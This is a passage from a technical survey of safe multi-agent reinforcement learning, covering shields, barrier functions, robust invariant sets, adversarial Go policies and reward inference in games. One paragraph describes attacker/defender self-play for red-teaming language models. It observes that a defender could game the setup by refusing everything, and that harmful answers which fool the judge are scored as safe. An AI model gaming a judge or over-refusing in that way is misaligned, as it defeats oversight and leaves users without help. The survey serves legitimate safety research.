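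Agents that can't communicate need separate lists of permitted actions, and every combination of actions from these lists must be safe. For the robots, a centralised shield would allow three of the four joint actions. Separate lists would have to ban one robot from the corridor, which also rules out one of the three safe combinations. *Shield decentralization for safe multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) presented an algorithm that decomposes a centralised shield.

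A shield also has to recognise states that are not yet unsafe but from which a violation is inevitable. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from a wall it can no longer avoid a crash by braking. Li and Azizan developed an algorithm, multi-agent dual policy iteration, that identifies such states while the agents learn their task. Let h(s) be the safety margin in state s, which is negative if the state is unsafe. The safety value of a joint policy satisfies

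Vₕ(s) = γₕ min{ h(s), Vₕ(s′) },

where s′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor. The value is non-negative exactly when the policy keeps the team safe forever from state s. Each agent has a safety policy, which ignores rewards, and a task policy. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The agents update their safety policies one after another to raise Vₕ.
2. In every state from which these policies can keep the team safe, the algorithm permits the joint actions after which they could still do so.
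3. The agents update their task policies one after another. Each chooses the action with the highest long-term reward among those permitted given the others' current choices. In all other states, they copy the safety policies.

An agent always has a permitted action in step 3, because it can keep its current one. Improving the safety policies can only add to the permitted joint actions. The task policies therefore improve until no agent can gain by a permitted change, which makes them a constrained Nash equilibrium. Unlike the turn-taking algorithm in the previous section, this method does not need to start from a safe joint policy.

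The proof applies to finite games with exact calculations. Even then, the agents may fail to find some of the safe states. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam towards a low wall and can clear it only if both lift at once. If neither can improve safety by lifting alone, the algorithm can get stuck on safety policies that treat the state as unsafe.

For larger problems, Li and Azizan replace the exact values and policies with neural networks, in an algorithm called MADAC. MADAC cannot list the permitted actions in a continuous space, so it gives each agent a penalty weight instead. They acknowledge that this version does not in general have the strict guarantee.

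The experiments tested MADAC on three simulated walking robots, each in two versions that divided its joints among two, three or four agents. The robots had to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. Two of them also had a speed limit, and the third, a four-legged robot, had to avoid zigzag walls. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with similar or fewer violations by the end of training. But on the simplest robot, it heavily violated the speed limit early in training, before it learned to slow down. A shield with a correct model would have prevented these violations.

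### Barrier functions and constraint manifolds

For vehicles and drones, which choose speeds and directions from a continuous range, engineers often use control barrier functions. Let b be the distance between two vehicles beyond the required minimum. The controller requires that

db/dt ≥ −κb,

where κ is now a positive constant, so the vehicles must approach more slowly as the gap shrinks. With κ = 0.5 per second, they may close a 10-metre gap at 5 m/s and a 2-metre gap at 1 m/s. At every moment, the controller looks for the action closest to the intended one that satisfies all such conditions, typically by solving a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem.

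When both vehicles move, they have to divide the permitted closing speed. At a gap of 10 metres, each could approach at 2.5 m/s, or one could approach at 4 m/s and the other at 1 m/s. *SafeDiSTL* cites two alternatives to a fixed split. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2023) adjust the split according to risk, and Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) learn how to divide responsibility in different situations.

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a faster controller with learning. Every eight time steps, a neural network gives each agent a nearby target position. A simple controller chooses an action to reach the target, and a safety controller with no learned parameters then corrects that action.

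The correction turns each limit into an equation. If h ≤ 0 means that an agent is far enough from a neighbour, the controller adds a variable μ ≥ 0 for the unused margin and keeps h + μ = 0. The combinations of states and margins that satisfy all these equations form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller's output has three parts. The first cancels movements that would carry the agent off the surface, including those caused by its neighbours. The second corrects small deviations, and the third follows the intended action along the surface. The controller calculates this output with a direct formula, so it doesn't have to solve a quadratic program. Guo and colleagues estimated that training would take 9.4 hours, compared with 137 hours for a barrier-function controller on the same hardware.

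Each agent in a pair enforces the full distance limit rather than a share of it. But the required distance includes room for braking, and for two agents the controller calculates this room by assuming that both will brake. If the gap between them is closing at 2 m/s and each can brake at 1 m/s², the controller allows 1 metre for braking. If only one of them brakes, they need 2 metres.

Guo and colleagues prove that agents who start with valid margins never violate the limits. The proof assumes continuous time, separate dynamics for each agent, accurate observation of neighbours and an action strong enough to make the correction. It also assumes that an agent is never at more limits at once than the number of directions in which it can steer. The proof therefore covers an agent moving in a plane when it is at the minimum distance from two neighbours, but not from three.

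They tested the system in six simulated navigation tasks with three agents. The table shows four of these tasks. The first number in each cell is the percentage of agents that stayed safe throughout, and the second is the percentage that also reached their goals.

| Task | Simple controller | With safety controller | With learned targets as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
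| Reach assigned goals | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
| Assigned goals, bicycle-like vehicles | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Drones | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |

The safety controller accounted for most of the gain in safety. On its own, it often left agents blocking one another, and it reduced the share of bicycle-like vehicles that reached their goals. The learned targets solved much of this coordination problem in the drone task and in the task where agents had to cover all goals. They helped less with the bicycle-like vehicles and hardly at all in the plain task with assigned goals. Because safety does not depend on the neural network, the agents were almost always safe from the start of training, unlike those trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian and other learned methods.

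This also helps explain why safety carried over to larger groups. Guo and colleagues trained the network with three agents and tested it with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size. The share of safe agents stayed close to 100%, while it fell sharply for the learned methods. But each agent considers only its three nearest neighbours, so it is more likely to overlook a relevant one when the map is crowded. The measure is also the share of agents that stay safe rather than the share of runs without a violation, so if each of 21 agents independently stayed safe with probability 99.8%, about 4% of runs would include a violation.

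Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations, under 2%, to this restriction to the nearest neighbours, discrete time steps, too many simultaneous limits on an agent and errors in estimating neighbours' positions. They consider the controller less suitable for tasks with complex physical contact, such as moving an object together. In the package task with one obstacle, the sensitivity method had no comparable guarantee and violated the limit in 18% of runs.

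## Keeping safe when another agent is hostile

The methods in the previous section rely on every agent to cooperate. For example, the controller of Guo and colleagues leaves enough room between two vehicles only if both of them brake. An agent that cannot count on cooperation needs a policy that stays within the safety limit whatever the others do. Engineers also model wind, slippery ground and faulty sensors as the moves of an opponent, because a policy that withstands the most damaging disturbance also withstands an accidental one.

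### The price for the two robots

The robots must keep pq at or below 1/2, where p and q are their probabilities of taking the corridor. To meet this limit with any partner, including one that always takes the corridor (q = 1), a robot must keep its own probability at or below 1/2. If both robots do this, they earn at most 3.00, and only when both take the detour. They could earn up to 3.09 if each could trust the other to keep its probability at or below 0.707.

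A hostile partner may also try to lower the reward, 3 − p − q + 3pq. It does the most damage by entering the corridor when p is below 1/3, which leaves a reward of 2 + 2p, and by taking the detour when p is above 1/3, which leaves 3 − p. The first robot can therefore guarantee itself at most 8/3, by choosing p = 1/3. This is within the cap of 1/2, so the safety limit does not reduce the guaranteed reward. But if the robots must never meet in the corridor, the first robot always has to take the detour, and a hostile partner can reduce the reward to 2.

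### States from which an agent can stay safe

In a game with several states, an agent must also avoid states from which the opponent could force a violation later. The car in the previous section, braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, needed 40 metres to stop. If an opponent can cancel up to 1 m/s² of the braking, the car needs up to 50 metres. If the car is 45 metres from a wall at that speed, it has not crashed yet, but the opponent can already force a crash.

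The robust invariant set is the set of states from which some policy keeps the agent safe forever, whatever the opponent does. A stronger opponent makes this set smaller. For example, an opponent that can cancel 3 m/s² of the car's braking raises its stopping distance to 100 metres.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, compute this set with a max-min recursion. Let h(s) again be the safety margin in state s, a the agent's action, b the opponent's and s′ the next state. The safety value of a state is then

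Vₕ(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of min over b of Vₕ(s′) }.

This value is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent plays for safety and the opponent plays to undermine it. It is non-negative exactly in the robust invariant set. In the formula, the opponent responds to the agent's action, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. A guarantee has to hold for every possible run, so a policy that randomises between two actions is only as safe as the more dangerous one.

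To solve the equation by repeated updates, Li and colleagues replace its right-hand side with

(1 − γₕ) h(s) + γₕ min{ h(s), max over a of min over b of Vₕ(s′) },

where γₕ is slightly below 1. Each round of updates then shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γₕ. At γₕ = 0.99, the error halves in about 70 rounds. The solution differs slightly from the true safety values, but the difference vanishes as γₕ approaches 1.

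### Dual policy iteration against an opponent

Computing the whole set before learning the task works in small games. In large ones, the agent would estimate the set from situations unlike those it later meets while doing the task. Li and colleagues therefore improve a safety policy and a task policy together, as Li and Azizan later did for cooperating agents. Against an opponent, each round of dual policy iteration has three steps:

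1. It computes the safety policy's worst-case safety value for each action in each state. The safety policy then switches to the action with the highest value.
2. It finds the states from which the safety policy can guarantee safety. In each of these states, it permits the actions after which the safety policy can still do so, however the opponent replies.
3. In these states, it improves the task policy by solving a matrix game, as minimax-Q does, but with only the permitted actions. In all other states, the task policy copies the safety policy, since an agent that may be unable to avoid a violation has no reason to pursue rewards.

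The safety values never fall from one round to the next, and they cannot exceed the best achievable values, so they converge. The set of states that the agent considers safe never shrinks, and it grows until it equals the full robust invariant set. Inside this set, the permitted actions already guarantee safety, so the remaining problem is an unconstrained zero-sum game. Unlike Li and Azizan's cooperating agents, which can miss some safe states, a single agent facing an opponent finds them all.

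The proof covers finite games with exact calculations and deterministic transitions, but its treatment of rewards is inconsistent. The formula for evaluating a task policy assumes that the opponent can respond to the action the agent has drawn, while the improvement step assumes that the opponent can respond only to the action probabilities. In matching pennies, the first player's guaranteed payoff is −1 under the first assumption and 0 under the second. The safety guarantee does not depend on this difference.

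For continuous tasks, Li and colleagues developed DRAC, an algorithm that replaces the exact values and policies with neural networks. It trains two adversaries, one to cause violations and one to lower the reward. Like MADAC, it enforces the limit through learned penalty weights, so the proof no longer applies. They tested it in simulation on balancing a pole on a moving cart, driving a car around a track and walking on two legs. The adversary's forces could be half as strong as the controller's in the pole task and a quarter as strong in the driving task.

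DRAC and a simpler version without the reward adversary were the only methods that stayed safe in every test. Two methods designed for safety without an opponent stayed safe only when there was no adversary. The simpler version also stayed safe against the reward adversary, which was not part of its training. This agrees with the theory, since the system can be kept inside a robust invariant set against any opponent of the assumed strength, whatever its aim. With no adversary, DRAC also earned more reward than the two methods designed for that setting.

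However, the adversaries in these tests were the ones DRAC had learned, so only DRAC had trained against them. Training a new adversary against each finished policy would be a stricter test, and the experiments with Go programs below show how much this can change the result.

### Learning which states are dangerous

Dual policy iteration requires the agent to know where each pair of actions leads. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) removes this requirement for zero-sum games with a fixed number of steps. The agent starts without knowing which states are unsafe or where actions lead. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step using what it has learned so far. It marks a state as dangerous if, for every action it could take, the opponent has a reply that might lead to an unsafe or dangerous state at the next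 step. It then solves the game without the actions that would allow such a reply.

At first the agent treats everything as safe until experience shows otherwise, so it cannot avoid all violations. With S states, A actions for the agent, B for the opponent and H steps per episode, the total violation after T steps is at most of order

√(ST) + S²ABH²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Safe steps do not offset unsafe ones, as they do in the bound of Ding and colleagues. The first term comes from noisy measurements of how unsafe each state is. The second arises because the agent learns that a transition is possible only when it happens. There are at most S²ABH such surprises, and each can spoil one episode of H steps.

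The second term can be large even in a small game. With 25 states, four actions per player and ten steps, it is one million. The violation in a single step is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has taken well over a million steps. The bound also does not rule out an opponent who could hold back a damaging move during learning and use it later. The agent would have no record of where that move leads and would treat it as harmless.

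### Training against a learned adversary

An agent can also prepare for an opponent by training against one. Li and colleagues credit Pinto and colleagues (2017) with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which one neural network learns a task while another learns to disturb it. They describe the resulting agents as robust in performance and the training as more stable. But the method protects the reward and has no separate safety limit. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a version with an added bonus for staying safe still violated the limits heavily, even without an adversary.

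Training two networks against each other does not guarantee that they settle, and they can cycle like the players in matching pennies. An adversary that is too strong can also prevent the other agent from learning. Suppose that a system's error grows by 10% per step if nobody intervenes. At each step, a controller removes an amount equal to 30% of the current error, and an adversary adds a fraction g of it. The error is then multiplied by 0.8 + g per step, so it dies out if g is below 0.2 and grows without limit if g is above 0.2. Once every run ends in failure, the controller gets little information about which of its actions are better. A very weak adversary avoids this problem, but the controller also learns little from it.

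Later methods vary the opponent or the environment as well. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which chooses environments and opponents in pairs because an opponent's difficulty can depend on the environment. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), the opponents are robot control programs that change in response to each other. Two eight-generation studies produced successful repairs but also recurrent failures, so the paper recommends testing new programs against earlier opponents as well as the latest one.

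(A second learning agent does not have to be hostile. In Mguni, Islam and colleagues' *DESTA* (2023), it takes over the controls when it expects a violation, and pays a small cost for each intervention so that it doesn't intervene needlessly.)

Researchers also use self-play to train language models for safety. One model, the attacker, writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers. The defender, which may be another model or the same model in a second role, learns to answer safely. A separate judge, often a model too, scores the answers. The attacker adapts as the defender improves, so the defender meets requests that a fixed collection would not contain. The defender also needs a reward for helping with harmless requests, because otherwise it could succeed by refusing everything.

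In the zero-sum version of this game, an equilibrium defender has the best guaranteed score against any attacker the game allows. But training may stop far from an equilibrium, in which case this guarantee may not hold. The guarantee also concerns the judge's score, so a harmful answer that fools the judge counts as safe.

### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

A program can become very strong through self-play and still be far from an equilibrium. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues gave early evidence of this in *Adversarial Policies* (2020). They trained opponents to play against simulated humanoid robots. These opponents won by moving in strange ways that disrupted the other robot's behavior, without becoming good at the game themselves.

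The best-known example is KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo, which made this a single-agent problem. The adversaries used less than 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. They won more than 99% of games when KataGo did not search ahead, and more than 97% when it searched enough to be superhuman.

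Two copies of KataGo that play each other with random colours each win half of their games. One could raise its share to 97% by switching to the adversary's policy, so the Nash gap is at least 0.47 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

In the most effective attack, called the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones and doesn't detect the threat to the ring in time to save it. Human experts have learned to win the same way, and the attack also works against other superhuman programs. In self-play, KataGo had rarely needed to evaluate such positions correctly, because its opponent misjudged them too.

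*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started a small share of the training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional network caused the weakness.

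They then trained new adversaries against the defended programs. In the table, "visits" measure how much the defended program searches before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Program | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
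| KataGo in May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training data. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to another cyclic adversary, which got KataGo to build a larger ring. The transformer program was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks, so convolutional networks cannot be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation.

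The nine-round experiment shows most clearly why a defence needs to be tested against a new opponent. With moderate search, each version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. But the separately trained adversary won 81% of its games, although its training used less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. Its attack was another variation on the ring. People find all these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger.

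The defences helped somewhat. New adversaries did worse when KataGo searched longer, and the final version was harder to attack at high visit counts than the original. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness partly by how much computation a successful attack requires, which captures this kind of partial progress. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well later versions of KataGo resist attack.

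"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" describes Go as a favourable case for robustness, because the rules strictly limit what an opponent can do and the program tested is far stronger than any human. The failure of three plausible defences in Go is therefore a warning for other fields. Robustness may still be possible, even in Go, because an exact equilibrium policy would not have such a weakness. Self-play has not found such a policy.

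### Teams in which some agents are misled

A cooperative team can also be attacked when none of its members is hostile. In Zhu, Jiang and Kong's *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker slightly distorts what some agents observe. These agents still follow their trained policies, but they act on inaccurate observations. The others observe correctly and may partly compensate for their teammates' errors.

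Errors can compound because the cost depends on joint behaviour. Suppose both robots take the detour. If false information sends either robot alone into the corridor, the expected cost remains 0, but if it sends both, the cost is 1.

Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the added cost that captures this effect. When the disturbance affects observations at a single step, the bound is proportional to

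m²ε,

where m is the number of affected agents and ε is the largest permitted distortion. Doubling the distortion doubles the bound, while doubling the number of affected agents quadruples it. If the disturbance continues throughout an episode, the bound has a further term proportional to m³ε², because early errors lead the team into states it would not normally visit. The bound also grows with how sharply the agents' policies react to small changes in their observations.

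The measured costs rose more slowly than the upper bound, which only limits how high they could go. The table shows average costs per episode in a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, under disturbances designed to increase the cost. WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag are two other methods for training teams under safety limits.

| Training method | No disturbance | One agent affected | Two | Three |
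|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

With three affected agents, the added cost was between 1.6 and 3.2 times as high as with one. If it had grown with the square of the number of affected agents, it would have been nine times as high. The results also varied a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 41 for MACPO with three affected agents.

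In all twelve disturbed cases in the table, the average reward was slightly above its normal level. An operator who monitored only task performance would therefore have missed the problem. Tests with random noise would not reliably have revealed it either. Random distortions of the same size on three agents raised MACPO's cost to 128.8, almost as much as the targeted ones did, but left MAPPO-Lagrangian's at zero.

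Zhu and colleagues argue that safety training can itself create a weakness, because agents that coordinate to respect a shared limit become more predictable. Their experiments do not establish this, since all four teams had trained with safety limits and were not compared with teams trained without them. The tests were also a worst case, because the attacker had full access to the agents' policies and the state of the environment, and a real attacker might know much less.

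They suggest two defences, comparing the observed safety cost with the predicted cost while the system runs and training teams under coordinated disturbances. The second is also adversarial training, so the Go results apply to it, and a team that withstands the disturbances it trained with may still fail against new ones. A designer who needs a guarantee can treat every agent that might be misled as an opponent and keep the team inside a robust invariant set. For the robots, this means capping each at 1/2 if either could receive false information about when to enter the corridor but would still respect its own cap. If false information could override one robot's cap, the other's cap of 1/2 would still keep the expected cost within the limit, but if it could override both, no choice of caps would guarantee this.

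## What equilibrium behaviour reveals about rewards

The agents in the previous sections received rewards and had to find good policies. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the policies and has to infer the rewards. Even a single agent's behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. Having several agents adds to the ambiguity, because an equilibrium shows how each agent responds to what the others actually do, but not how it would respond if they did something else.

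### What a lone agent's behaviour leaves open

Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is optimal. Nor does potential shaping, which adds

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a next state s′, where φ can be any function of the state. Take a commuter with γ = 0.9, and let φ be 10 in the office and 0 everywhere else. The commuter now earns an extra 9 for entering the office, loses 1 for every further step inside and loses 10 for leaving. For anyone who starts outside, the discounted total of these changes is zero, whatever they do. An observer therefore cannot tell from the commuter's movements whether the changes are part of the reward.

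This ambiguity is often harmless. If the inferred reward makes the observed policy the only optimal one, a machine that optimises it in the same environment will behave like the commuter. Problems arise when other policies are equally good under the inferred reward.

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes, as entropy regularisation implies, reveals more about its reward, because the odds of its choices show how much better one action is than another. Freihaut and Ramponi credit Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) with finding conditions under which an observer can identify a lone agent's reward up to a constant. The observer has to see the agent pursue the same reward in two environments whose dynamics differ enough that a shaping term that fits one does not fit the other.

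### The feasible reward set of a pure equilibrium

With several agents, the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the observed behaviour an equilibrium, has a simple form if the equilibrium is pure, meaning that nobody randomises. Let a* be the joint action that the agents take in state s, and let Vᵢ(s) be agent i's value there. If the agents take some joint action a once and then return to the equilibrium, agent i gets

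Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′),

where the sum is over next states. Let Dᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − Qᵢ(s, a) be what agent i loses compared with the equilibrium. Solving for the reward gives

rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Dᵢ(s, a).

The equilibrium restricts D as follows:

- Dᵢ(s, a) = 0 if a = a*.
- Dᵢ(s, a) ≥ 0 if agent i is the only one who departs from a*.
- Dᵢ(s, a) can be any number if another agent departs from a*.

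Conversely, any V and D that meet these conditions define rewards under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. The terms in V are the shaping ambiguity that already exists for a lone agent, while the third condition exists only because of the other agents. (The formula that Freihaut and Ramponi print sets D to zero in the third case. This would exclude rewards that their own stag-hunt example counts as feasible, so the version here leaves D free.)

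The unconstrained part of the reward function grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state, but for each agent the equilibrium restricts D for only two of them, a* and the agent's own deviation from it.

Suppose an observer sees both robots take the detour every time and knows that no hidden cost limit keeps them out of the corridor. This behaviour shows that neither robot would gain by entering the corridor alone. The reward for entering together could still be 4, its actual value, or −100.

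### Stag hunts that look alike

Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt to illustrate the problem. In this game, two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and they do best if they choose the same animal. The table shows one set of payoffs from an earlier version of their paper and two other sets that they present. Each cell gives the first hunter's payoff and then the second's.

| Joint action | True game | Candidate A | Candidate B |
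|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First stag, second hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| First hare, second stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the observer only ever sees both hunters choose stag, all three games are feasible, but they differ in their other equilibria. In the true game, both hunters choosing hare is also an equilibrium. In candidate A it is not, because stag is better whatever the other hunter does. Candidate B has new equilibria in which one hunter chooses stag and the other hare, which earns both of them nothing in the true game.

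The new equilibria in candidate B depend on ties, because a hunter whose partner chooses stag gets 2 either way. If each hunter would strictly lose by leaving the observed equilibrium, hare cannot be a best response to stag, and no such equilibrium exists in a game with two hunters and two actions. Inference can also go wrong without ties. Suppose the real payoffs are those of candidate A, but the observer infers the ones in the "True game" column. Agents trained on the inferred payoffs may settle on hare, where each really gets −1 and could gain 1 by switching to stag. If they play repeatedly with γ = 0.99, this gain adds up to 100.

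Agents trained on inferred rewards can end up with a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ), even if the observer knows the equilibrium and the environment exactly. Freihaut and Ramponi prove this with a game in which one failure to coordinate moves the agents permanently to a worse state. A lone agent with a uniquely optimal policy under the inferred reward does not face this risk.

One remedy is to accept only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game. The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 1/4. Hunters randomize this way only if both actions have the same expected reward, so matching a stag hunter must be worth three times as much as matching a hare hunter. However, an observer usually sees only one equilibrium, and computing even one can be intractable.

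### What quantal responses add

Let τ again be the weight of the entropy bonus. In a quantal response equilibrium of a one-shot game, agent 1's policy π₁ and agent 2's policy π₂ satisfy

τ log( π₁(a) / π₁(a′) ) = Σ π₂(b) [ r₁(a, b) − r₁(a′, b) ]

for any two actions a and a′ of agent 1, where the sum is over agent 2's actions b. The left side depends on how much more often agent 1 chooses a than a′. The right side is the average advantage of a over a′ against agent 2's observed policy.

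Suppose that the first hunter has τ = 2 and the second has τ = 1. In the true game, they hunt stag with probabilities 0.784 and 0.894. Let x be the advantage of stag over hare against a stag hunter, and y the advantage of hare over stag against a hare hunter. If the observer knows both values of τ and that the hunters have the same payoffs, the two policies give

0.894x − 0.106y = 2 log(0.784/0.216) ≈ 2.58

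0.784x − 0.216y = log(0.894/0.106) ≈ 2.13.

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which rules out both candidate A (x = 2, y = −1) and candidate B (x = 0, y = −9). (The example follows one by Freihaut and Ramponi, with corrected values of τ.)

The calculation depends on several favourable conditions. If both hunters had the same τ and played alike, the two equations would be identical. If their payoffs could differ, each hunter would have two unknown advantages but only one equation. The general level of the payoffs can't be inferred from choices between stag and hare, since adding 5 to every payoff leaves those choices unchanged.

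In a Markov game, the equation also contains the values of future states, but the reward still appears only as an average over the other agent's actions. With ten states and five actions per agent, agent 1's policy gives at most 50 equations for 250 rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that the observer can at best identify this average reward without further assumptions.

Observing a robot with different partners gives additional equations for its rewards. With τ = 0.5, a robot enters the corridor 12% of the time if its partner always takes the detour, and 98% of the time if its partner always takes the corridor. From these frequencies, an observer can infer that the corridor is worth 1 less than the detour in the first case and 2 more in the second. If the observer also knows that the robots share a reward and tests the second robot in the same way, the observer can determine all four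 rewards up to an additive constant.

The corresponding theorem for Markov games is narrower because it requires agent 1's average reward to be the same against two opponents who influence the transitions differently. This can hold if the opponents mainly affect which state comes next, but it does not hold for the robots, whose immediate rewards change with the partner.

Freihaut and Ramponi also favour quantal responses because they take a regularised game to have only one equilibrium. That is true of zero-sum games, but in other games it depends on τ. If both hunters have τ = 0.25, there is one equilibrium in which they almost always hunt stag and another in which each hunts stag less than 3% of the time. An observer can still use the equations at either equilibrium, but agents who later train on the inferred rewards may settle on the other one. In Freihaut and Ramponi's experiments with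 simple games, rewards recovered from quantal responses did not create new pure equilibria, and they correlated more closely with the true rewards than those recovered from Nash equilibria.

### Zero-sum games and models of the payoff

In a zero-sum game, the same payoffs determine both players' behaviour, so the observer can use both policies to infer the payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, with quantal responses and a known τ. If the players have m and n actions, the first policy gives m − 1 equations, one for each comparison with a reference action, and the second gives n − 1, but there are mn payoffs. With three actions per player, there are four equations for nine payoffs, and with ten there are 18 for 100.

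Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features:

r(a, b) = θ₁φ₁(a, b) + … + θ_dφ_d(a, b).

Only the weights θ are unknown. For two competing firms, the features might be market share and profit margin, and the weights would show how much each matters. The equations are linear in the weights and have a unique solution exactly when their coefficient matrix has rank d, which requires d ≤ m + n − 2.

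An observer may be unable to infer the rewards even with at least as many equations as unknowns. Suppose the players in matching pennies win or lose an unknown stake θ. This gives two equations for one unknown, but the players choose heads half of the time at any stake, so both equations reduce to 0 × θ = 0. The rank is zero, and the observer cannot determine θ. If the first player instead wins 2θ when both coins show heads, the players no longer choose heads half of the time, and the observer can work out θ from the frequencies.

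When the rank condition holds, the method of Liao and colleagues first estimates the two policies from observed actions, then uses least squares to find the weights that best fit the equations. When the condition fails, they describe the whole set of weights that fit. They also extend the approach to Markov games, where the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities as well. In all cases, the answer depends on the chosen features. If the features leave out something the players care about, the equations can still have a unique solution, but it will be wrong.

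### Rewards that add up

Identification becomes easier if agent 1's reward is additively separable, which means that

r₁(s, a, b) = f(s, a) + g(s, b).

In a one-shot game, g is the same whichever action agent 1 takes, so it cancels when one compares two of agent 1's actions. The equation above becomes

τ log( π₁(a) / π₁(a′) ) = f(a) − f(a′),

and agent 1's policy reveals f up to a constant, whatever agent 2 does. In a zero-sum game, agent 2's policy reveals g in the same way. There are then (m − 1) + (n − 1) unknown differences, exactly as many as there are equations.

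But a one-shot game with separable rewards involves hardly any strategy, since each agent has an action that is best whatever the other does. Separability also fails badly in the robot example. Each robot loses 1 by entering the corridor alone. If these effects added up, entering together would earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, but the actual reward is 4.

Separability is less restrictive in Markov games, where agents can still affect one another through the transitions. Freihaut and Ramponi consider two environments with the same rewards and the same policy for agent 2 but different transitions. Subtracting one environment's equations from the other's again cancels the terms in g, leaving as unknowns the values of each state in each environment, 2S in total for S states. If the system has rank 2S − 1, it determines these values up to a constant, and with them agent 1's average reward. Agent 1's behaviour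 still does not show how it would rank agent 2's actions, because g enters the equations only as an average over those actions.

### How much data the observer needs

So far, the observer has known the policies and the transition probabilities exactly. Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the number of samples needed to estimate them, assuming access to a simulator. For a pure equilibrium, the bound is of order

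R²γ² S A₁A₂…Aₙ / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here R is the largest possible reward, Aᵢ is the number of agent i's actions, and ε limits the Nash gap of the equilibria that the inferred rewards produce.

The product of the action counts comes from estimating the transitions, since the method samples every joint action in every state equally often. Ten agents with two actions each contribute a factor of 1,024, and each additional agent with two actions doubles it. Observing the behaviour takes far fewer samples because no agent randomises, so the observer needs to see each agent only once in every state. For ten agents and 100 states, that is at most 1,000 observations. To estimate the transitions in the same game, the observer has to sample each of 102,400 pairs of a state and a joint action many times.

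Quantal responses add a factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the lowest probability with which any agent takes any action. The mistakes that make these responses informative therefore must not be too rare. When τ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, an agent's probability of choosing an action that is worse by 1 drops from 12% to 1.8%. If this is the rarest action, the factor grows about 1,900-fold.

These are upper bounds for one way of sampling, so they do not show that every method needs this much data. For one-shot games, both zero-sum and general, *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) reports the first rates that no method can improve on in the worst case.

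### Treating the other agents as part of the environment

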